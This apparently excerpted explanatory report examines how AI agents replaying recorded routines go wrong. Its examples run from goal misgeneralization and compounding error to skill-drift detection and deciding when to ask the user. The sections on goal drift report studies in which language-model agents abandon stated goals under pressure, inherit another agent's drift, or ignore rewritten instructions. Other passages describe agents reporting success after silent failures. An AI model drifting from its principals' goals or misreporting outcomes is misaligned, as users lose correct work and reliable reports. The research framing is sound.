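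*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The imitator performs the task, the expert labels each situation it encountered with the correct action, and the imitator trains again on all the data so far. After several rounds, the data include situations that the imitator's own mistakes produce. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, the expected cost grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*².

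Later theory suggests that the severity of the problem depends on the training method and the type of action. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth if the training penalty rises as the imitator assigns a lower probability to the expert's action, and if the imitator applies the same rule throughout the task. The result assumes that the imitator can learn the expert's real rule, which it can't if a user decided by looking at something off the screen. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) finds that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions vary continuously, as in steering a robot arm. Error growth is less severe when the agent chooses among separate options, such as buttons.

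Developers of language-model agents have returned to the older remedy. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a method in which the model being trained starts a programming task and a stronger model takes over partway, so that the training data include examples of how to continue from where the weaker model left off. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) alternates between the two models within a task. This produced better programming agents than imitating only the stronger model's runs, and a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed typical agents twice its size.

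A user's recording shows a successful order but seldom shows how to get back from the wrong product page, which is the kind of gap DAgger was meant to fill. A script that replays the recording exactly will continue on the wrong page with steps meant for another. A language-model agent can often return to the right page because it has learned about web pages from far more than this recording.

Compounding error is easier to notice than a wrong goal. An agent that drifts away from the recorded situations tends to end up somewhere odd and get stuck, while one that has picked the sponsored coffee stays on familiar pages.

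### Whether the agents had goals

Shah and colleagues accept the objection that these experiments do not show an agent with a goal. The CoinRun agent is a network that turns pixels into button presses, and "it wants to reach the end of the level" may be no more than a convenient description. Their definition requires only that the behaviour fit a task other than the intended one and fit it well, not that the agent represent a goal internally or desire to pursue one. That is enough for someone who has received the wrong coffee, because the loss is the same whatever happened inside the agent.

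Langosco and colleagues use a statistical test to make the description more precise. The test compares two explanations of an agent's path through a grid. In one, the agent was heading for a particular square, and in the other, it was reacting to its surroundings by a fixed table of responses. Paths that led efficiently to the wrong square got a probability of 0.9999 of being goal-directed, and paths that wandered at random after a changed start got 0.07. The researchers had written the rules that generated these paths, so the results show that the distinction can be drawn but don't show that trained networks fall on one side of it. The researchers also say that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

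A goal inferred from behaviour is a hypothesis, and several goals may fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have been moving right, or heading for the wall that always stood at the end of a level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. It went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the coin. Describing the agent as having a single goal would have hidden this difference and might have led to wrong predictions on a third kind of level.

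### How a stored routine differs from a trained agent

Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust abilities, and some substitute for the intended goal must coincide with it during training but not afterwards. When an agent replays a routine, the language model's abilities come from its earlier training, and the substitute, such as "first in the list", comes from the recording.

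Shah and colleagues' definition therefore fits some replays better than others. Suppose a user would never pay more than $20, and the routine buys the usual brand at $31. If a language-model agent that reads prices makes the purchase, this is goal misgeneralization, because the agent could have respected the limit if the skill had mentioned it. If a macro that can't read prices makes the same purchase, it is a capability failure, because the macro could not have respected the limit.

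A mistake is easier to repair in a routine written down as a skill than in a trained network. The rule "move right" existed only in a network's weights. Langosco and colleagues needed special levels to identify it, and each new training run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor. A user can correct a line in a skill in a few seconds, although a condition that nobody wrote down is no easier to see in a skill than in a network.

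The trained agents did have the advantage of a correct reward on every level, while a routine comes from one or a few demonstrations and no reward. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training and that a learned goal may depend on any of them. They imagine an assistant that scheduled Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic it keeps booking restaurants, although it knows she would prefer a video call. This hypothetical case illustrates how a circumstance that never varied can become part of the goal, as the old coffee machine did.

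The largest difference between the CoinRun agent and a language model is prior knowledge. To the CoinRun agent, a coin was a pattern of pixels with no more meaning than a wall. A language model's general knowledge should keep it from adopting many of the odd rules that a network trained from scratch might learn. The experiments can't show how often a replaying agent will go wrong. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were designed to display the failure, so they reveal little about how likely it is in practice.

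### Whether knowing the goal protects an agent

An agent can follow a pattern in past behaviour even when it also has the goal in plain words. Shah and colleagues showed this in an early test with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt told the model to give the value of an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3 once all variables were known. It included ten worked examples in which a computer asks the user for the unknown values and then evaluates the expression. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, so it wasn't merely copying the number of questions. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?", as though it had to ask at least one question before answering.

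Gopher dates from 2021, and a current model would be very unlikely to ask what 6 is. Recent experiments use longer records and stronger models. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents run a simulated investment fund with a stated goal, such as maximizing profit, while receiving messages that pressured them to pursue a competing goal. All the agents drifted from the stated goal to some extent, but they drifted less when their instructions strongly emphasized it.

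Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated this with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. The agents had to maximize profit while emails and news items urged them to invest in companies with low emissions. The drift score runs from 0 to 1, and when all the money is invested, it equals the share in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o mini drifted, while the newer models' scores stayed at almost exactly zero.

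The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini. Each one received the record of a 30-step run in which that model had drifted, and continued for ten more steps under the same instructions:

- Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, adopted the drift and generally increased it.
- The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering typically identified the right goal but had trouble pursuing it.
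- GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to maximizing profit.

A model's obedience to its standing instructions in other situations poorly predicted whether it would inherit drift. Qwen3-235B was among the models most likely to keep to those instructions when a user's message directly contradicted them, yet it readily continued another agent's mistakes. A record of past actions apparently influences a model differently from an instruction, which fits the experience-following that researchers have found in agents with memory.

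Some of the drift was a failure to undo old decisions. In one variant, GPT-4o mini first had to favor low-emission stocks for 32 steps and then switch to profit. Most of the models that later took over understood that profit was now the goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but didn't sell the old ones. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps. The wording of the instructions also mattered for some models. In the main takeover experiment, GPT-5 mini followed the goal perfectly only when it was told explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held.

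The effect was much smaller in a second setting, a simulated emergency room. The agents had to put insured patients first, and "drift" meant putting the sickest first instead. After taking over a drifted run, every model except Qwen3-235B recovered almost fully. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the models' own values may also have contributed. Both settings offered a choice between only two goals, with ten runs or fewer per condition. Stronger models have since replaced all of those tested.

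A user's demonstration was right when the user recorded it, unlike GPT-4o mini's run, which was wrong under the goal it had been given. Another experiment by Menon and colleagues is closer to the user's situation. One model pursued profit for 15 steps, as instructed. The researchers then rewrote its standing instructions to tell it to minimize emissions, without sending a message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. Even the models that failed had the new goal in writing, which an agent replaying a demonstration may not have. For example, when an office buys a capsule coffee machine, nobody may think to rewrite the skill that orders the beans.

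## How an agent can check that a routine's assumptions still hold

An agent has to test the assumptions behind a coffee order before placing it, or it may order beans for a machine that takes capsules. It needs a list of those assumptions, and a recording of one successful order is a poor source for one.

### What a success leaves open

On the day of the recording, the shop listed the usual brand, the bag cost $14, the card was valid, the office was open, and it was a Tuesday. Together these conditions were enough for the order to succeed, but the recording doesn't show which of them were necessary, because there is no failed order to compare it with.

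Suppose a system notes ten conditions that were true, and the routine works whenever some unknown subset of them holds. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible subsets, and the successful order fits every one. An agent that insists on all ten will refuse to order on a Wednesday, while an agent that insists on none will send coffee to a closed office. Another run can narrow the field, depending on what changed and how the run ended:

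| Second run | What it shows | Subsets left |
|---|---|---|
| Success, all ten conditions true again | nothing new | 1,024 |
| Success on a Wednesday, the other nine true | the order doesn't need a Tuesday | 512 |
| Failure, only the card no longer valid | the order needs a valid card | 512 |
| Failure, card invalid and office closed | the order needs at least one of the two | 768 |

When a system learns a routine's requirements from a log of past runs, a successful run can only rule out conditions that didn't hold at the time. The system needs a failed run to confirm that a condition is required, and people seldom record their failures. Silent failures make this worse because the log records them as successes. If the agent orders coffee for a closed office and reports that it finished, the system will conclude that the office doesn't have to be open.

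Some newer systems learn from failed runs. *SkillSentry* (2026) combines the text of a skill with steps extracted from successful and failed runs, and it accepts an agent's final output only after the agent has completed the required steps. A user with one recording doesn't have such a collection, so the missing preconditions must come from another source.

### Triangle tables

In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972), programmers specified in advance what each of the robot's actions required, so these requirements didn't have to be inferred. The robot, at the Stanford Research Institute, moved between rooms and pushed boxes. Its planner, STRIPS, had a precondition for each action, a list of facts the action makes true, and a list of facts it makes false. For example, to push a box through a door, the robot must be in the same room as the box, and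 the door must lead to the next room. Afterwards, the robot and the box are in the next room and no longer in the old one.

The system stored each finished plan in a *triangle table*, which shows what every step needs and where it comes from. Here is one for a three-step coffee order:

| | True before the start | Supplied by step 1 | Supplied by step 2 | Supplied by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
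| Step 1: open the product page | shop lists the brand | | | |
| Step 2: add the bag to the basket | brand is in stock | product page is open | | |
| Step 3: pay | card is valid | | bag is in the basket | |
| Goal | delivery address is the office | | | shop has the order |

The original tables also include effects that no later step uses, and they mark the facts that matter. This version shows only the marked facts.

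A program called PLANEX supervised the execution. Before each action, it determined which remaining part of the plan could still reach the goal. A part can run if everything its steps need is already true, apart from what those steps will supply to one another. Fikes and colleagues call this set of conditions a *kernel*. In the table, the kernel for a step is the rectangle that runs from that step's row down to the goal and includes only the columns to the left of that step's column.

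| Part of the plan still to run | Kernel: what must be true now |
|---|---|
| None | shop has the order; address is the office |
| Step 3 | bag in basket; card valid; address is the office |
| Steps 2 and 3 | product page open; brand in stock; card valid; address is the office |
| Steps 1 to 3 | brand listed; brand in stock; card valid; address is the office |

PLANEX starts at the top row of this second table and works down until it finds a kernel that is true. It performs the first step that kernel covers, checks the result and searches again. If a colleague has already put the bag in the basket, PLANEX goes straight to payment. If a click on "Add to basket" has no effect, the kernel for steps 2 and 3 is still true, so PLANEX repeats the click. If the card has expired, no part of the plan can reach the goal, so PLANEX requests a new plan from STRIPS before opening any page. A script that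 only repeats its steps would not fail until the checkout.

The preconditions also helped the system separate parameters from constants. It first replaced every constant in a plan with a parameter, then repeated the proof that each step's precondition would hold, and restored whatever restrictions the proof required. In one plan, the robot goes from room 1 to room 2 and pushes a box back into room 1. The generalized plan lets the robot push the box into a third room instead. But if the only available push works from room 2 into room 1, the procedure keeps room 2 as a constant. A system that has only a list of clicks can't do this proof, so it has to guess which values can change.

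A true kernel is sufficient for the rest of the plan to work, but the plan may still work when a kernel is false. For example, the shop might accept an expired card's replacement automatically. The larger limitation for coffee is that the table contains only what the actions need to work. Payment needs a valid card but works as well at $31 as at $14, so every kernel that was true at the old price is true at the new one.

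### Storing the reason for each choice

The triangle table doesn't record the reason for choosing an action over its alternatives. Carbonell (1983) proposed keeping it. He imagines a programmer who has written a sorting program in Pascal and now needs it in Lisp. Translating it line by line would give a bad Lisp program. The decision to split the list and sort the parts separately still applies, but the choice of data structure may not. In his method, *derivational analogy*, a system therefore rechecks the reason for each decision that led to the old solution.

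To make this possible, the system stores the goal that each step serves, the alternatives it rejected, the reasons for its choices and the facts on which they depended. Carbonell also wants it to store "volatile assumptions" that the statement of the problem omits, such as another agent's cooperation or a state of affairs that changes with time. For the coffee order, the record might look like this:

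| Decision | Reason | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Order beans | the office machine grinds beans | which machine the office has |
| Choose the usual brand | colleagues drink it and the price is normal | their taste, today's price |
| Reject the large bag | it was out of stock | today's stock |

When a reason no longer holds, the system first looks for another reason that would support the same decision. If it finds none, it can reconsider the alternatives, try to restore the missing condition, or abandon the old solution. It can restore only conditions it controls. For example, an agent can log in again but can't lower the price of coffee. The system can also reconsider a rejected alternative, such as the large bag, once the reason for rejecting it no longer applies. One failed reason doesn't necessarily invalidate the later decisions, since they may not depend on it. Carbonell leaves open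 how many reasons must fail before the system should abandon the old solution.

In *Derivational Analogy in PRODIGY*, Veloso and Carbonell (1993) describe the first full implementation of the method, built into a planner. The planner applies a *syntactic* test of whether each old step can run in the current state and a *semantic* test of whether there is still a reason to run it. For example, if a coffee machine that used beans has been replaced by one that takes capsules, the old step of ordering beans passes the syntactic test, because the order can still be placed, but fails the semantic test, because the new machine can't use beans.

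Storing the reason for a step can keep a planner from repeating a solution that no longer works. In one of their examples, a rocket has to carry objects from A to B and can't return. While solving the problem for two objects, the planner tries flying too early, finds that it can no longer fetch the second object, and stores this as the reason for loading first. Given four objects, a literal replay would load two, take off and strand the others. The planner instead rechecks the stored reason and delays the flight until all four are aboard. Solving the four-object problem took an average of 117.5 seconds from scratch and 7.75 seconds with the two-object solution as a guide.

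The stored reasons also partly show which conditions mattered. The planner works backward from each goal to identify the facts that the solution used, which Veloso and Carbonell call its *footprint*. Suppose a robot has to move a box to another room and open a door. The key to a locked door is in the footprint if the robot takes the route that requires unlocking it, but not if it pushes the box through a different door that is already open. Using footprints to choose which old solution to follow reduced the planner's search by a factor of 2.6 in one test domain and 2 in another, compared with planning without any old solution. Counting all matching facts equally reduced it by factors of 2 and 1.5.

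These planners could store their reasons because they had made the decisions themselves. For a user's recording, a language model has to infer the reasons, and rechecking a wrong one is worse than not checking, because it can confirm a wrong choice. If the model wrote "chosen because it was the cheapest" but the user had a different reason, the recheck will approve a $12 bag because it is the cheapest.

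An agent may also know that the reason for a routine has changed and still fail to act on the change. In an exploratory analysis, *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) reports 25 runs in which an agent received both a revised requirement and a plan based on the old one. In 15 of them, the agent followed the old plan and took a wrong action. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark with 400 scenarios about outdated memories, likewise finds that a model can recognize that a memory is out of date without applying the new information. Models were also easily misled by questions that assumed the old information was still true, and "order the usual beans" is a request of that kind.

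An agent can also err by discarding everything that a new fact might affect. To guard against this, *TRACE* (2026) uses a scanner to list old statements that a new one could invalidate, then a verifier to check each pair against the original observations. A conversation about trains doesn't invalidate an existing itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation made for the old destination. By the same standard, an email that mentions capsules is only a reason to look further, but a delivery note for a capsule machine is a reason to doubt that the user still needs coffee beans.

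### How SkillGuard separates changes that matter from changes that don't

The shop, the bank and the office calendar change constantly, but most of the changes don't affect the order. Programmers who write skills have the same problem with *drift*, changes in outside software that make a skill out of date. A program can easily check every web address and version number in a skill, but a new version of a package matters if the skill installs that package, and not if a comment merely mentions it. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a system called SkillGuard that works out the role of each value before checking whether the value has changed.

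It begins by extracting assumptions. A pattern-matching program collects explicit mentions of 15 kinds, such as web addresses, version limits and command options. A language model then adds assumptions that the text only implies, such as the expected format of a reply, and turns each one into a record with four parts:

(type, role, value, passage in the skill)

A value's role is *operational* if the skill relies on it to run or to give a correct result, and *incidental* if changing it would make no difference, as with a badge or a tutorial link. Most skills yield 15 to 40 records.

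Next, SkillGuard compares the records with known changes, each with a type, an old value, a new value and a source. It reports a problem only if the record is operational, its type is compatible with the change's type, and its value matches the old value. Two values match if one contains the other or if they share at least two meaningful words, though for some types one shared word is enough. If it has no list of changes, SkillGuard checks the operational values against live sources such as package registries.

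To repair a skill, SkillGuard gives a language model the skill, the broken assumption, the passage it came from and, where available, the old and new values. The model writes two versions, and SkillGuard accepts the first that contains the new value but not the old one.

To test all this, Fan and colleagues assembled DriftBench, which has 880 pairs of a skill and a possible change:

| Kind of pair | Number |
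|---|---|
| Harmful change, proposed by a language model and then validated | 174 |
| Harmful change that really happened, from registries and changelogs | 107 |
| No change | 49 |
| Change of formatting only | 300 |
| Changed value that the skill doesn't depend on | 250 |

People audited a fifth of the pairs. They corrected details in 14 of the 176 but never changed the verdict on whether the skill had gone out of date.

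The comparison with other methods supports the idea of assigning roles first:

| Method | Alarms that were right | Harmful changes found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every value, whatever its role | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Compare package versions with a database | 80% | 11% | 10% |
| Extract assumptions in a single model pass | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| SkillGuard with its best model | 100% | 76% | 0% |
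| Run the skill in a complete test environment | 100% | 100% | 0% |

SkillGuard raised no false alarms in 599 harmless cases, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%. It found between 24% (with Qwen3-235B) and 76% (with Qwen3.6-Plus) of harmful changes, depending on the language model. Running the skill works better than every other method, but it requires a complete working copy of the environment. A coffee shop doesn't offer one, and a trial run on its real site would place an actual order.

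The researchers then scanned 49 real skills without a list of known changes. They had established beforehand that 22 of the skills were out of date. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them among those 22, so 86% of its alarms were right, but it missed the other 10. Reviewers later decided that the two remaining alarms were also real problems. One was a documentation page that had moved, although Fan and colleagues mention such a redirect as a change that may be harmless. The rate of zero false alarms evidently makes the boundary between operational and incidental mentions look sharper than it is. Two people labelled 200 mentions by hand and found that about one in ten of those SkillGuard had marked as operational were incidental.

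Naming the broken assumption made repairs far more successful. A model that knew only that the skill was out of date repaired 2 of 20 skills (10%), while one that received SkillGuard's record repaired 25 of 32 (78%). A model given a plain description of the change repaired 12 of 20 (60%), and the difference between 60% and 78% could be due to chance. The 78% also excludes changes that SkillGuard did not detect. Of the 42 cases in the results by type of change, it detected 32 and repaired 25, or 60% of the total. It did best with new addresses and version numbers, and repaired none of the three changes to a login method, which require changing the procedure itself.

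SkillGuard's central distinction, between operational and incidental details, is harder to apply to shopping. A program can check whether a skill depends on a version number by running the code. But suppose the coffee skill contains the line "Buy the usual brand, $14." The price is operational if the user would refuse to pay much more, and incidental if the skill's author only noted it in passing. The purchase goes through either way, so running the skill doesn't show which it is. The repair rule could then do harm. If a repair replaced "$14" with "$31", SkillGuard's test would accept it because the skill contains the new value and not the old one, and the agent would pay $31 from then on without a warning.

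### Other approaches to maintenance

*ContractSkill* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) checks web skills while they run. It converts a skill that a model has written into steps with explicit preconditions and postconditions, which a program tests against the page's address, text and form values. When a step fails, the program reports one of five errors, such as "target not found" or "wrong page state", and a model edits only the part responsible. On 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, Qwen3.5-Plus succeeded 28.1% of the time without a skill, 10.9% with the skill it had written and 37.5% with the repaired version. On simpler web tasks, repaired skills succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 60.5% when the model rewrote a failed skill freely.

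Precondition labels did not help in the Google Slides experiment, where no program tested them during the run, so the benefit here probably comes from testing the conditions and using the result. The repairs also relied on a program that could tell whether the task had succeeded, and a user's routine seldom has one.

Before using a skill, the web agent in *DRIVE* (2026) compares the skill's description with its current intention and the page in front of it, and falls back on ordinary clicks and typing if they don't fit. *SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) maintains a library of skills between tasks by merging duplicates, repairing or retiring skills that fail, and adding checks to skills that have none. In simulated household tasks, its own agent succeeded 79.5% of the time, 8.8 percentage points above the best alternative, but the maintained library improved other agents that look up skills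 by at most 2.9 points. The health measure in *SkillOps* would not detect a skill that buys the wrong coffee. A skill loses points for having no check, but checking only that a confirmation page appears would earn full marks, and every purchase that finishes without an error counts in the skill's favor.

Several papers give more responsibility to whoever writes the skill. *SkillLens* (2026) observes that the first version of a skill may omit critical assumptions, and has a person and a model diagnose and refine it together. *Work2Skill* requires its agent to turn any important uncertainty into a stated limitation or a condition that a later agent can observe. It also forbids lasting changes that the task didn't authorize. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) recommends listing the cases in which a skill does not apply and the changes after which an agent must repeat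 its earlier checks. For the coffee order, those changes would include a new delivery option, which can raise a total that the agent has already approved.

Much less is known about whether skills remain valid after their environment is updated. According to *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), most research evaluates them in a fixed snapshot of that environment.

### A checklist for the coffee order

A practical checklist has to cover more than the shop's page. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, point out that a stored login can give an agent access long after the user meant it to end. The right to place an order therefore needs a check of its own, as does the purpose of the order. The table sorts the assumptions by who or what can settle them:

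| Area | Assumption | Settled by |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Exactly one listed item has the recorded brand and product name | program |
| Interface | The button the agent is about to click belongs to that item | program |
| Interface | A button with new wording still does the same thing | model |
| Values | The bag has the same weight as before | program |
| Values | The total, with delivery, is within the user's limit | program, once the user has set a limit |
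| Values | "New recipe" on the label still means the usual coffee | model, or the user if taste is the issue |
| Authority | The agent is logged in to the office account and the card is valid | program |
| Authority | The terms haven't turned a single purchase into a subscription | model |
| Authority | The user may still spend the office's money on this | user, or whoever controls the budget |
| Purpose | Nobody has ordered coffee in the past three weeks | program, if it can read the order history |
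| Purpose | No message or calendar entry suggests a closure or a new machine | model |
| Purpose | People in the office still want these beans | user |

The third column depends on what the user has written down. Only the user can decide whether $31 is too much until the skill contains a limit, such as $20, that a program can compare with the price. Having a program check as many items as possible makes the results more consistent, because comparing two numbers gives the same answer every month and a model's judgment may not. But each limit is also an assumption. If coffee prices rise everywhere, the user may be willing to pay $22, and the program will still reject that price.

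The checks that a model makes need the most care. A program that finds two matching products reports two, but a model asked whether coffee labeled "new recipe" is still the user's usual coffee will nearly always give an answer, even without evidence. Asking the model to quote the words on the page that support its answer lets a program at least confirm that the words are there.

The agent can check the card, the order history and the calendar before it opens the shop, as PLANEX would. It should check the price just before payment, because the total can change at checkout. How the agent should handle an assumption it can't confirm, including whether to interrupt the user, depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

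### When every check passes and the result is still wrong

Suppose the office has bought a capsule machine, and the agent checks every item that a program can test. The shop has the right beans at $14, the card is valid, the account is the office's, and the last order was a month ago. These results are all correct, and they show that the agent can buy the beans and is allowed to, but they don't show whether anyone can still use them.

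*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on skills, defines a skill's applicability condition as a function of what the agent observes and its current goal. The shop's page supplies only the observations. The agent is likely to take its goal from the request, "order the usual coffee", but that request describes a means to the user's actual goal, which was for people at work to have coffee to drink. Buying beans served that goal only as long as the coffee machine ground them, and the recording never showed the machine.

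More checks of the same kind don't help, because they all draw on the same source. If the card, the stock and the price provide no evidence about whether the office has a new machine, passing a hundred such checks doesn't change the probability that it has one. Checking the office's recent purchases could change that probability a great deal.

A postcondition has a similar weakness if the system derives it from the demonstration. Suppose the system wrongly infers that the user wanted the first item listed. It writes the step "add the first item to the basket" and the postcondition "the basket contains the item that was first in the list." A month later, a sponsored coffee is listed first, the agent buys it, and the postcondition is true. The postcondition cannot detect this error because it is based on the same wrong inference as the step.

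Checks that a program generates from the type of action can also pass when a routine's assumptions no longer hold. Lu and colleagues use templates which state that a field should contain the typed value after typing, and that the page should change after a click. If a user recorded a sales report routine in June and the agent replays it in August, the agent still types "June 30" into the date field, and the program confirms that the field contains "June 30". When the agent clicks "Approve" on a refund for goods that never came back, the page changes as expected, so that check passes too. The designers built these checks to catch clicks that miss their target, and the checks do this well.

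A useful postcondition has to rely on evidence that the routine didn't already use. In the coffee order, the agent could compare the product name in the confirmation email with the name on an earlier order the user was happy with. This check would catch an order for the sponsored coffee even if the skill contained the wrong rule. But it would still pass if the agent ordered the usual beans for an office with a capsule machine. To catch that error, the agent would have to find out whether anyone had opened the last bag.

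## When a replaying agent should continue, ask or stop

An agent that can't find out whether anyone has opened the last bag of coffee can place this month's order, ask the user, or stop and leave the basket unpaid. The best choice depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much trouble asking would cause.

### Weighing a mistake against a question

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's intended action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of asking. If the user's answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask when

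*p* × *L* > *c*

In the coffee example, two demonstrations left "cheapest" and "usual brand" with probabilities of about 0.37 each, and "usual brand only under $20" with about 0.25. When the usual brand costs $31, an agent that acts on either of the two leading hypotheses has about a 0.63 chance of being wrong. Suppose a wrong bag costs the office $20 in money and trouble, so that buying has an expected cost of about $12.50. A question that takes a minute of the user's time might cost $1, so the agent should ask. With these figures, it should buy without asking only if it is at least 95% sure, because the cost of asking divided by the cost of a mistake, *c*/*L*, is 1/20.

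Stopping has a cost too. If the office runs out of coffee because the agent wrongly bought nothing, the loss might be $5:

| Choice | Probability of being wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the $12 bag | 0.63 | $20 | $12.50 |
| Buy the $31 bag | 0.63 | $20 | $12.50 |
| Buy nothing | 0.75 | $5 | $3.75 |
| Ask | – | – | $1 |

If the user is on holiday and doesn't answer, the agent should buy nothing, even though that is the choice most likely to be wrong. A system that always acts on its most probable hypothesis would buy something.

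The dollar amounts are invented, and a real agent would have to estimate them. A rough estimate is enough here, since asking would still be better than buying even if a wrong bag cost only $2.

### When the answer changes

Suppose the shop allows free cancellation for a day, and cancelling takes $1.50 worth of the user's time. If the user notices every wrong order in time, the expected cost of buying falls to about 94 cents, and the agent could buy first and report what it did. But a wrong order that the user doesn't notice in time still costs $20, so the user would have to catch more than 99% of wrong orders for buying first to be cheaper than asking.

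The agent also has no reason to ask when its hypotheses lead to the same action. On a day when the usual brand costs $14, is the cheapest and appears third in the list, the three leading hypotheses all select the same bag. Only "first item listed", with a probability of 0.003, selects another. The expected cost of buying the usual brand is about 6 cents. An agent should therefore add up the probabilities of all hypotheses that lead to the same action, as SMARTedit did, and ask only when a different action has a high enough total probability.

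This calculation fails if the true intent isn't among the hypotheses. In an office with a new capsule machine, the agent would still put the chance of a mistake at 0.3% and order beans that nobody can use. It could reserve some probability for "none of these", and with the figures above it would ask once that probability exceeded about 4.7%. The agent can't get that probability from the demonstrations. A record of how often the user has corrected similar orders could provide a rough estimate, but a user with one recording has no such record.

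The same weighing gives different answers for other routines:

| Situation during replay | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The report routine contains June's dates, and it is August | Use the latest full month and mention the change | The user can rerun the report in minutes |
| The second flight of the day now leaves at 7:00 instead of 9:30 | Ask before booking | A wrong ticket can be expensive, and the user can answer in a word |
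| The refund page lacks the words "Return received", which earlier approved orders had | Leave the refund pending and ask | A day's delay costs little, and the money may be hard to recover |
| A supplier's invoice has a new bank account number | Stop until someone has called the supplier on a known number | A transfer is hard to reverse, and the user may not know whether the account is genuine |

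In the last case, asking the user to approve the payment isn't enough, because a question reduces the risk only if the person answering knows more than the agent does.

### How often to reconsider a settled routine

An agent can ask only about doubts it has noticed, and looking for reasons to doubt takes time. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that plans are useful partly because people don't keep reopening them. People have limited time to deliberate, so they settle some questions in advance, which lets them work out the details and lets others rely on what they will do. They lose these benefits if they reconsider a plan at every step, but they need to reconsider sometimes to avoid carrying on after the reasons for the plan have gone.

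In *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), Pollack and Ringuette described a simulated robot in an unpredictable, changing world, which researchers could use to compare policies for when an agent should reconsider its plan. They expected the best policy to depend on the environment. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in 1991 with a simplified version, in which holes appeared on a grid and the agent scored points by reaching them before they vanished. The world kept changing while the agent planned its route. A *bold* agent completed its whole route before reconsidering, and a *cautious* agent reconsidered after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and measured the share of available points each agent collected.

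Cautious agents did worse than bold ones when the world changed slowly, because they spent time re-planning routes that were still good. They did better when the world changed fast, because bold agents kept walking toward holes that had vanished. Agents could also do better by reconsidering their plans after particular events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for.

Little changes during the two minutes it takes to place a monthly coffee order, but a lot can change between orders. The agent should reconsider the order at the start of each run and again just before payment, rather than after every click. It should also respond to events, such as a delivery note for a capsule machine. Unlike the Tileworld agents, which could find out whether a hole was still there, a shopping agent may have no way to see that the office has stopped using beans, so it may have to ask from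 time to time even when nothing looks wrong.

How often it should ask depends on how fast the need for beans is likely to lapse. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that the office stops needing them, each unwanted order wastes $14, and a question costs $1. If the agent asks before every *n*th order, the average monthly cost is roughly

1/*n* + 0.02 × 14 × (*n* − 1)/2

The last factor is the average number of unwanted orders between the change and the next question. Asking every month costs $1.00 a month, every three months about $0.61, and once a year about $1.62, so every three months is best. The agent should ask every time if the chance of a change is 10% a month, and about every eight months if it is 0.2%.

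### Turning doubt into a request for help

A language model doesn't normally keep a list of hypotheses with reliable probabilities, and it can be confident about a wrong answer. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that selects a set of options likely to include the right one. Their system, KnowNo, plans for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. For example, a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

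KnowNo decides whether to ask in four steps:

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each letter a probability.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

The threshold comes from *N* example situations in which the researchers have marked the right option. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right option. To reach a success rate of 1 − ε, the software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The threshold is 1 minus that score.

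With 19 examples and a target of 90%, the software takes the 18th-lowest score. If that score is 0.75, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.25. Suppose the usual coffee costs $31, and the model gives a probability of 0.42 to buying it, 0.33 to buying the $12 bag, 0.14 to buying nothing, and the rest to other options. Two options pass, so the agent asks. If the usual coffee cost $14, the model might give 0.92 to buying it, and the agent would buy it without asking.

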